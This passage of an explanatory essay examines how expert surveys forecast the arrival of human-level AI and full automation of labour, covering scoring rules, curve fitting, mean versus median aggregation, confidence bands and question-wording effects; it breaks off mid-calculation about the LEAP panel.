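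But much of the disagreement is real. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a shorter account of Adamczewski's analysis, reports that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2103 at between 25% and 100%. Anyone who really means 100% will be wrong if it hasn't happened by then, as will anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, while any other probability can only be better or worse.

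A scoring rule measures how much better or worse. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For both, lower is better.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Their expected Brier score is

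q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

The table applies both rules to the earlier answers of 4%, 30% and 75% for HLMI within 20 years, to their average, and to an answer of 50%.

| Probability given | Brier score if HLMI arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if HLMI arrives | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
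|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.92 | 0.00 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 36% (average of 4%, 30% and 75%) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.45 |

The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If HLMI arrives, the person who said 4% gets a Brier score about twice that of the person who said 30%, but a logarithmic score almost three times as high. Someone who said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

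We can score a whole timeline in the same way. A respondent who gave the 2023 medians for HLMI in the fixed-years framing put 10% on the first 10 years, 20% on the next 10, 20% on the 20 years after that, and 50% on everything later. If HLMI arrives in 2045, the correct range will be one the respondent gave 20%, for a logarithmic score of 1.61. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the four ranges 25% would score 1.39, which is slightly better. If HLMI takes more than 40 years, the respondent will score 0.69, which is much better than 1.39.

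We can't learn much from a single event about who had real insight. If HLMI arrives within 20 years, that favours the person who said 75% over the person who said 30% by a ratio of 2.5 to 1, which luck could easily explain. The ratio against the person who said 4% is about 19 to 1. To separate skill from luck reliably, we need scores on many events. Those scores also depend on the standard used. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted only one miss among the 2016 forecasts it checked against the experts' own 90% intervals, but a later survey round made its author less impressed.

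### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also used a set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, the year when someone gave a 50% chance, and the median expert's date when the source was a survey. This made the predictions comparable but discarded most of their information about uncertainty.

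Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had made no visible difference, and that we should be far more uncertain about any AI timeline.

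The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" there, exactly the number of supposed experts. That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

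Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Even without the mistake, the comparison would have been weak, because with groups of 62 and 33, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 10 points. The study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

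Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups no longer look the same. AGI researchers answer more like futurists than like other AI researchers, and people outside all three fields expect a much longer wait. This removes the evidence that experts and laypeople are interchangeable, though it doesn't show that any group is accurate. AI Impacts had already pointed out that similar answers would be only weak evidence against the experts, because laypeople may get their views from experts.

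Sotala argued that the paper's overall conclusion still stood, because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to develop in this area. The disagreement is a reason to doubt individual experts, but not necessarily the group, as the example of the crowd with ten ranges shows.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look. A prediction can have failed by 2012 only if it named a date before 2012, so a 1970 prediction that AI would come in 2050 couldn't be on the list. The list therefore favors predictions of short waits, however good or bad the forecasting was.

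The psychological research is harder to answer. People develop reliable judgment on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but forecasting AGI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. The only feature of the task that Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecasters' favour is that people expect and tolerate errors. AI Impacts replied that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, and that it hadn't investigated how badly they do on questions like this one. It guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but could still be "fairly informative".

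The most worrying pattern in the data is a possible cluster of forecasts at around 20 years away, for which AI Impacts found weak evidence. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both tend to say 20 years, they can't both be right, and the answer's popularity has little to do with its truth. A larger survey would only reinforce the shared mistake. However, AI Impacts found little evidence that a bias causes the cluster. ESPAI's results also don't fit a fixed habit of saying 20 years, since the predicted wait for HLMI more than halved between the 2016 and 2024 rounds, although the 2023 respondents who named a year themselves gave a median of 20 years.

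## How thousands of answers become one curve

ESPAI's 2023 headline date for HLMI comes from 5,142 pairs of a year and a probability, three from each of 1,714 people. The respondents only typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data using other curves and other ways of combining them to find out which choices affect the result.

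### Fitting a curve to three points

AI Impacts needs the curves to combine its two answer formats. Someone who names 2043 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving hasn't said how likely it is by 2033, which respondents in the fixed-years framing had to estimate. A curve fills in the missing years. It also makes the survey rounds comparable, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next.

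Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) uᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ᵘ du

The scale θ (theta) stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines whether the probability starts building right away or only after a delay. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

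A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but may miss the third. The median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 52 years, close to the median answer of 50. But suppose someone answers 10, 20 and 200 years, perhaps because they expect HLMI soon if current methods work and very late if they don't. The curve through their first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years. By year 200 it is practically at 100%, although this person saw a 10% chance that HLMI would take longer.

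The fitting software chooses k and θ to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities p and the curve's probabilities p̂:

Σ(p − p̂)²

For the person who answered 10, 20 and 200 years, this rule picks a curve that misses the last point. The curve gives 100% at 200 years instead of 90%, a squared error of only 0.1², or 0.01. Any gamma curve that came closer to that point would miss the other two by more.

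Throughout the data, Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't match all three of a respondent's points, it often ran almost exactly through two and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. The typical fit was acceptable, but he informally estimated that more than 15% were extremely poor.

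He tried two remedies. One was to keep the gamma curve but fit it with the log loss:

−Σ[p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty where the respondent had doubts. In the example of 10, 20 and 200 years, the last point alone would add about 3.1 to the log loss, compared with 0.3 for a perfect match, so that point would now influence the fit. The other remedy was a more flexible curve he had developed himself, which passes through all three points. He also tried other standard distributions, such as the Weibull.

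None of this changed the aggregate much. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. Part of the reason is that an error that looks enormous in odds can be only ten percentage points in probability. If 15% of respondents had curves ten points too high in some year, the average for that year would be 1.5 points too high. A bad curve can be off by more between the stated points, but not all bad curves are off in the same direction.

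A better-fitting curve doesn't make estimates reliable for years far beyond those the respondents considered. Respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL had median answers of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve through the 2% and 10% points reaches 50% after about 160 years and 90% after about 370. A Weibull curve through the same points reaches those levels after about 140 and 280 years. None of these respondents gave estimates for the 22nd century, so the later dates come from the choice of curve.

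### Ways of combining the curves

Once every respondent has a curve Fᵢ, AI Impacts takes the mean of all n curves at each year t:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

On a graph, this averages the heights of the curves. One could instead average the curves horizontally, by taking the year in which each respondent's curve reaches 50%, averaging those years, and repeating this for every other probability.

Averaging the years works badly because one huge answer can dominate the mean. Among the roughly 860 respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and about 85% of answers were 50 years or less, but the mean was about 1,310 years. If all but one of them had averaged 30 years, a single answer of 1.1 million years would produce that mean. Early answers can't offset it, because no answer can be below zero. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years for a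 50% chance and about 508,000 years even for a 10% chance.

The median avoids this problem, because an answer of a million years counts the same as any other answer above the middle. Taking the median probability for each year also gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't tried to prove it. For an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves, the proof is short. The median probability in a given year is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the respondents' curves have reached 30% by then, which is also exactly when the median year for reaching 30% has arrived. The same argument works for any other probability.

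Another method takes the geometric mean of the respondents' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9. The method multiplies the n respondents' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities makes a large difference when someone gives a very low probability. Suppose two people give an event chances of 1% and 10%. The mean probability is 5.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/891. The square root of that is about 1/29.8, or a probability of 3.2%. If the lower answer is 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%. The odds now multiply to 1/8,991, with a square root of about 1/94.8, and the combined probability falls to 1.0%.

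If the person who said 0.1% had good reason to think the event ten times less likely than someone who said 1%, the combined forecast should reflect that. But if they were only overconfident, the geometric mean of odds gives one person's overconfidence a lot of influence.

The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on the ESPAI data, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are also so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and a group with both a 0% and a 100% has no geometric mean of odds. Winsorising, which means replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones, avoids this, but the result then depends on the cut-off. The table shows what happens when nine people say 30% and one says 0%.

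| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 27% |
| Median | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0% left as it is | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0% raised to 0.1% | 19% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0% raised to 1% | 23% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0% raised to 10% | 27% |

The last row equals the mean of probabilities, and Adamczewski found roughly the same match in the survey data. For both HLMI and FAOL, the published averages look much like a geometric mean of odds with every probability below 10% raised to 10% and every probability above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers that an extreme level of distrust, because the survey explicitly asked half the respondents for the years by which they put the probability at 10% and 90%. Still, he calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. He chose the median for his own curve because it gives the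 same result in both directions, but his confidence that this was an improvement was "very low".

One argument for the mean, which he doesn't discuss, is that its squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual probabilities. The median lacks this guarantee. If three people say 0%, 0% and 100% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.67. The mean, 33%, has a squared error of 0.44, while the median, 0%, has an error of 1. But a few people who are carelessly certain of an early date can raise the mean a good deal without affecting the median. All these methods also count every respondent equally, which is itself a choice.

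### What the choice does to the dates

The mean and median of the survey answers can be far apart even without fitted curves. The table covers the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years.

| Question | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
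| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The mean is higher than the median in every row because most people gave low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean is six times the median.

In later years the pattern reverses, because most people's curves are near 100% and a minority with low probabilities lowers the mean. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it gives a later 20% date, an earlier 80% date and a more confident forecast.

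He also made a larger change by pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, reasoning that the two questions describe nearly the same event. Fewer people had answered the FAOL question, so he resampled their answers to give both questions equal weight.

| Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves (published method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves (published method) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
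| Both questions pooled, mean (estimated from the rows above) | about 2036 | before 2080 | well after 2110 |
| Both questions pooled, median of flexible curves (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL figure of 2116 comes from Grace and colleagues. Adamczewski's own table has 2110 there, though he quotes 2116 elsewhere.

The estimated row separates the effect of pooling from the effect of the median. With equal weights, the pooled mean lies halfway between the two published curves. In 2037, the FAOL curve is at 10% and the HLMI curve a little above 30%, so the pooled mean has just passed 20%. In 2110, the curves are at about 50% and 80%, so the pooled mean is about 65%. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts the pooled mean's 50% crossing at about 2080. The true crossing is somewhat earlier because the real curves flatten as they rise.

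Pooling therefore accounts for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski gives a direct check on this, since keeping the questions apart and switching to the median hardly changes either 50% date. Switching to the median mainly affects the early and late dates. Pooling accounts for about 5 of the 17 years by which the 20% date moves, and the median for about 12. Pooling pushes the 80% date well past 2110, but the median brings it back to 2103.

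The 80% dates change so much because a mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves are still near zero, however certain the other respondents are. The median reaches 80% as soon as half the curves do. So 2843 mostly reflects how long the most sceptical respondents' curves take to rise, rather than a date that any large group of researchers had in mind. Many of the sceptics' curves are extrapolated from answers about the next 50 years.

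Whether to pool the HLMI and FAOL questions is harder to settle. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember one number whatever the survey's organisers do, and that publishing two lets people pick the one they like. He found seven papers citing the survey that reported either result. Six gave only HLMI, and the seventh gave both. He adds that refusing to pool the two questions is inconsistent, because the published curves already pool two answer formats that also produce very different dates.

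But a pooled date is meaningful only if both groups were predicting the same event. If they weren't, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this change, and most readers are probably safer using the two separate dates.

These choices also affect comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom reported the median respondent's date, and the Forecasting Research Institute does the same for its panel, while ESPAI's published dates come from an averaged curve. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) doesn't give the method behind the dates for the 2024 round. AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code, which allows either method, for later rounds. The choice between mean and median barely affects the 50% dates, so a change of method is unlikely to explain the HLMI date's move from 2047 to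 2042 in that round. A comparison of 20% or 80% dates would be much less reliable.

### Two camps on full automation

The published FAOL curve is a little below 50% in 2100, but few respondents see a roughly even chance of full automation by then. Adamczewski plotted how many respondents gave each probability in particular years. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and he calls opinion "extremely polarised".

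The clusters form gradually. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability and a small group gives it a high one. For 2500, most consider it nearly certain, but a significant minority still does not. The HLMI answers are lopsided in a similar way, but less so, and never form two such clear clusters.

Some of the polarisation may come from the method. Respondents who gave probabilities answered only for the next 50 years, so their positions in 2080 and 2100 are extrapolations. The two answer formats also produce different dates, which could push the clusters apart. But the answers were already far apart before any extrapolation. Among respondents who gave probabilities, at least 15% put the chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) within 50 years at 0%, and about 15% put it at 60% or more.

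When opinion is split into two camps, neither the mean nor the median can represent both, and the median can depend on a handful of respondents. Suppose 45 of 100 people give an event a 3% chance, 45 give it 97% and 10 give it 50%. The mean and the median are both 50%, a view that only 10 people hold. If six people move from the low camp to the high one, the mean rises to about 56%, but the median jumps to 97%.

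Earlier ESPAI graphs included a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves behind the aggregate to show the disagreement. Adamczewski instead shades the area that contains the middle half of the curves in each year, the change he is most confident about. Shading shows how wide the disagreement is, but not whether there are two camps. If the shaded area runs from 3% to 97% in a particular year, the answers may be spread evenly across it or clustered near its edges, and we can only find out which by counting how many answers fall in each part of that range.

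### What the narrow band measures

The published graphs also have a narrow band around the aggregate curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. This band is not the range within which 95% of experts' forecasts lie, nor does it have a 95% chance of containing the truth, though people often read it in one of these ways.

Grace and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how much the average curve would vary if a somewhat different set of people had happened to respond. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and averages that sample's curves. It repeats this many times, and the band around the average curve covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

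With this many respondents, the band is narrow even if they disagree completely. Their answers vary most when half say 0% and half say 100%, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. For the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the standard error of the mean would then be 50/√1,714, or 1.2 points. A 95% band is about twice as wide on each side, so it extends at most 2.4 points above and below the mean. For the 774 people who answered the FAOL question, the maximum is 3.5 points.

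A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual HLMI or FAOL curves, by contrast, would cover almost the entire graph, according to Adamczewski. He leaves the confidence band out of his own version. He is sure the survey's organisers interpret that band correctly but suspects some casual readers don't.

The band doesn't show how accurate the forecast is, because it leaves out any error the respondents share. It also leaves out uncertainty about how to combine their answers. Around 2031, the HLMI curve rises by roughly two points a year, so a band of 2.4 points on either side moves the date when the curve reaches 20% by little more than a year in each direction. Switching from the mean to the median in the pooled data moves that date by about twelve years.

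## How the wording of the question moves the answer

The wording of ESPAI's questions affects its 50% dates more than the method of combining the answers does. Replacing the mean with the median hardly moves those dates, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moves them by more than half a century. Readers can also try another method on the same data, but they can't change what the respondents were asked.

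A framing effect is a shared error, because a wording pushes everyone who reads it the same way, and more respondents don't reduce it. The organisers can detect it only by using more than one wording. If they assign wordings A and B at random, the two groups differ in nothing else except by chance, so with many respondents

average answer to A ≈ truth + common error + a

average answer to B ≈ truth + common error + b

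Here a and b are the amounts by which the two wordings shift the average answer, and the common error is the error respondents make under both. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the common error and leaves a − b. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 years and each group has 850 people, the averages would typically differ by only about a year and a half by chance, so a gap of 17 years must come from the wording.

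Subtracting one wording's average answer from the other's cancels both the true date and any error the two share. The experiment therefore measures how much the wording changes people's answers, but not which wording brings them closer to the true date. A gap of 17 years could mean that A is accurate and B is 17 years late, or that A is 60 years early and B is 43 years early. If both wordings concern the same event, we can infer only that at least one of the averages is wrong by half the gap or more.

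### Asking for a year or for a probability

In one of ESPAI's two big experiments, some respondents say how many years it will take for HLMI to reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing), and others give the probability of HLMI within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing). The fixed-years framing produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that HLMI reached a 50% chance in 17 years for the group that named years and in 34 years for the group that gave probabilities. The two framings should produce the same date, since someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should write "20 years" in the first and "50%" in the second.

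Those two figures depend on fitted curves, but the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates show the same thing.

| Probability of HLMI | Median wait among people who named years | Wait at which the median stated probability reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

In both rows, the predicted wait is twice as long when people give probabilities instead of years, as it is in the fitted curves. The median answers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% when people give years and 30% when they give probabilities.

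The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents who gave a probability for 2043, the median was 50%. Among those who named the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Giving a 50% chance by 2043 was therefore typical in the first group but unusually cautious in the second.

A change of format can also look like a change of opinion. If one survey round had used only the fixed-years format and the next only fixed probabilities, the expected wait for HLMI would have seemed to halve even if nobody had changed their mind. ESPAI avoids this by using both formats every time. The expected wait fell so much between 2022 and 2023 that even the fixed-years format, which produces longer waits, gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

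Comparisons with older surveys are less reliable. According to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, an early post about the 2016 survey, previous surveys had asked respondents to name years and got median dates between 2035 and 2050 for something like HLMI. In 2016, the respondents who named years gave a median of 2057. But AI Impacts had made the definition stricter, partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. Even when the question format is the same, the surveys still differ in their definitions and choice of respondents.

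A separate team found a similar effect when it used the same two formats in a 2019 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses forecasts from 296 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. In a regression predicting the logarithm of each person's wait for human-level machine intelligence, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570 (standard error 0.195), which means that format was associated with shorter waits.

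The timelines were about 43% shorter, not 57% shorter as the paper says, because the coefficient of −0.570 applies to a logarithm and e^(−0.570) is about 0.57. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 61% shorter, which includes ESPAI's halving. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested, and they ask people who cite the results to mention this. The 2019 result would be weak evidence alone, but it is stronger because it agrees with the three ESPAI rounds in direction and rough size.

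Nobody has established why the formats produce different answers. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future research, along with the question of which format gives more accurate forecasts. Respondents may take the numbers in the question as a hint about which answers are reasonable. The organisers could test this by offering 5, 10 and 20 years to some respondents and 20, 50 and 100 to others, then comparing the two groups' answers for 20 years.

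The fixed-probabilities framing may also leave sceptics without a good answer. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever happen can type 0% for each of the fixed years, but can't easily name the year by which it becomes 90% likely. Some sceptics may type a million, and others a more ordinary number that they don't believe. A "never" box would show how many people have this problem.

### All tasks or all occupations

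ESPAI's other experiment produced a much larger gap. The table converts each published 50% date into the number of years from the survey year.

| ESPAI round | Wait for HLMI (all tasks) | Wait for FAOL (all occupations) | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 120 years | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 69 years | 3.9 |
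| 2024 | 18 years | 74 years | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed by almost half since 2022, but both waits have also shrunk. The wait for FAOL is now a larger multiple of the wait for HLMI than in any earlier round, so the narrower gap may not mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

Both the size and the direction of the gap are strange. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) should also be able to do every job (FAOL). HLMI might require more than FAOL, since some tasks belong to no occupation, but it is hard to see how it could require less. FAOL should therefore arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier, yet researchers expect it decades later.

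The two experiments overlap, so some people get a combination of wordings that favours early dates and others get one that favours late dates. These are the median answers from 2023.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Probability within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% |

Researchers asked to name years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of a 50% chance within 20 years. Those asked to give probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) gave a median of 2% for the same period. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so if the two milestones are the same event, the gap comes from how the question was asked.

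Other answers in the survey give some evidence of which wording better matches researchers' detailed views about AI, but the evidence is mixed. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own research area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, each of these forecasts covers only one area. Human-level performance at everything requires even the slowest area to reach that level, so it could come much later than the median.

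The forecasts for narrower tasks give reason to doubt the HLMI date. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists 27 years as the 2023 forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years longer than the same survey's forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task. Different people answered the two questions, and some may not have counted a problem that no human has solved as a task for human workers. Still, the result fits a pattern of people giving later dates when they think about something specific.

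### Three possible causes of the gap

According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers still couldn't explain why the gap is so large after the 2024 round, though they thought differences in the definitions and the questions might contribute. The two questionnaires differ in at least three ways, and in ESPAI these differences always occur together.

Respondents may not regard occupations as bundles of tasks. A preprint of the 2023 paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, calls the relationship between the two "debatable". "Every task" may make respondents think of a list of separate exercises, like the ones researchers use to test their systems, while "surgeon" may make them think of a person who deals with frightened patients, takes responsibility for mistakes and handles unexpected problems. If so, people asked the HLMI question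 are imagining a smaller achievement than its definition describes.

The 2019 survey hints that respondents don't pay much attention to the exact definition. Zhang and colleagues asked their main group about a less demanding definition, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should have produced an earlier date than ESPAI's 2016 survey, which used a definition that covered every task. Instead, under the same method of analysis, the 50% date was 2060, two years later than the 2016 date of 2058. Opinion could have shifted toward later dates over those three years and hidden the effect of the definition. Zhang and colleagues also gave the old definition again to 49 of the 2016 respondents, and that group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could easily be chance in so small a group.

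The clearest test would be to ask the same people for both dates on one page and invite them to explain any difference. The gap would mostly reflect inattention if they brought the dates together, but if they kept the dates apart and gave reasons, they would be forecasting two different events.

Only the HLMI question also includes the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question are free to consider wars, pandemics and economic collapse, which would push their dates later.

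This can explain only a modest part of the gap, as a rough calculation shows. In 2023, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, at which point the FAOL curve was still just below 20%. Suppose the two groups agreed about everything except disruption, and that HLMI brings FAOL with it. Then

P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ P(no disruption by 2047) × P(HLMI by 2047, given no disruption)

If the left side is 20% and the last term is 50%, the chance of no disruption is at most 40%. The typical researcher would then have to see at least a 60% chance that science suffers a major breakdown within 24 years. A few respondents may think that, but it would be an odd view for the profession as a whole. The organisers could easily test this by adding the clause to half of the FAOL questionnaires.

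The last difference is what people are asked before the question. People who get the FAOL question have just given dates for four jobs and for an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written "100 years" for that occupation can hardly write "30 years" for all occupations. People who get the HLMI question aren't reminded of the hardest case in this way.

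AI Impacts favoured question order as the explanation early on. *Some survey results* says that asking about specific jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts. But the people who got the job questions also got the occupation wording and no clause about disruption, so the 2016 data couldn't separate these causes any better than the later rounds. To isolate the effect of order, the organisers could ask half of the FAOL group about all occupations before any single one.

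A single survey could test all three causes by using two definitions, each with or without the clause and with or without the job questions, for a total of eight versions. In 2023, about 2,490 people answered one question or the other, enough for roughly 310 per version. Comparing two halves of the whole sample, about 1,240 people each, would test each cause. Two of the eight versions would be the existing questions, so the series since 2016 could continue, though with fewer answers per round. The design would also show whether the causes reinforce each other, for instance whether the job questions matter only when the final question is about occupations.

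A harder milestone can get an earlier date, though researchers sometimes assume otherwise. HLMI is at least as hard to achieve as FAOL, yet it gets much earlier dates. For their narrower milestones, Zhang and colleagues changed the wording from "feasible" in 2016 to "achieved and made public" in 2019, which is harder to satisfy. They reasoned that if the 2019 dates were still earlier, beliefs must have changed, and 13 of the 18 forecasts were earlier. That reasoning is sensible if people respond to wording logically, but the HLMI and FAOL answers show that survey organisers can't take this for granted.

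### Percentages or one-in-X chances

The largest effect on record comes from a question about human extinction rather than the arrival of AGI. In a survey published in 2023 by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or 1 in 20. Other people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

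ESPAI also asks for the chance of extinction as a percentage, and its median answers have been 5% or 10%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers whether respondents who write 5% might mean a minuscule chance, and she thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers would be hard to interpret if 5% meant almost nothing.

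She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it is a separate question whether the tiny answers are more reliable than the usual ones. If a few examples were enough to change people's minds for good, she would expect people who think about the subject a lot to end up with very low probabilities. But ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

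Her first argument is strong for the median answer but weaker for the smallest ones, as she partly concedes. She wouldn't be surprised if many entries of 0% and 1% meant tiny fractions of a percent. The last argument compares different people, and those who worry about AI may be the ones who choose to think about it. The Karger result is also hard to interpret, because the people who saw the examples also answered in the "1 in X" format. Mentioning lightning may lower answers, but a percentage box may equally raise them towards familiar whole numbers. Giving some people the examples with a percentage box, and others the "1 in X" format without examples, would separate the two effects.

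For timelines, the wording of the question is most likely to distort answers where the probabilities are small. A median of 50% for HLMI within 20 years can't be one in a million rounded up. The 2% for FAOL within 20 years could be much more sensitive to wording, and so could the answers of people who see almost no chance of HLMI in the next decade. Nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on those questions.

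### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Survey results can also mislead when a report describes a different question from the one respondents answered. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert on its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. But the form had asked respondents to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

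Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in a November 2025 update to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A forecaster who predicts that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" hasn't said how likely they think rapid progress is. Similarly, a candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning the election.

The blogger titotal took up the criticism and worked out how far the numbers could diverge. The report's text, a footnote and the form itself had described three different questions:

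- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to choose "rapid" by mistake 20% of the time if it doesn't. Their answer about the panel's most common choice should be

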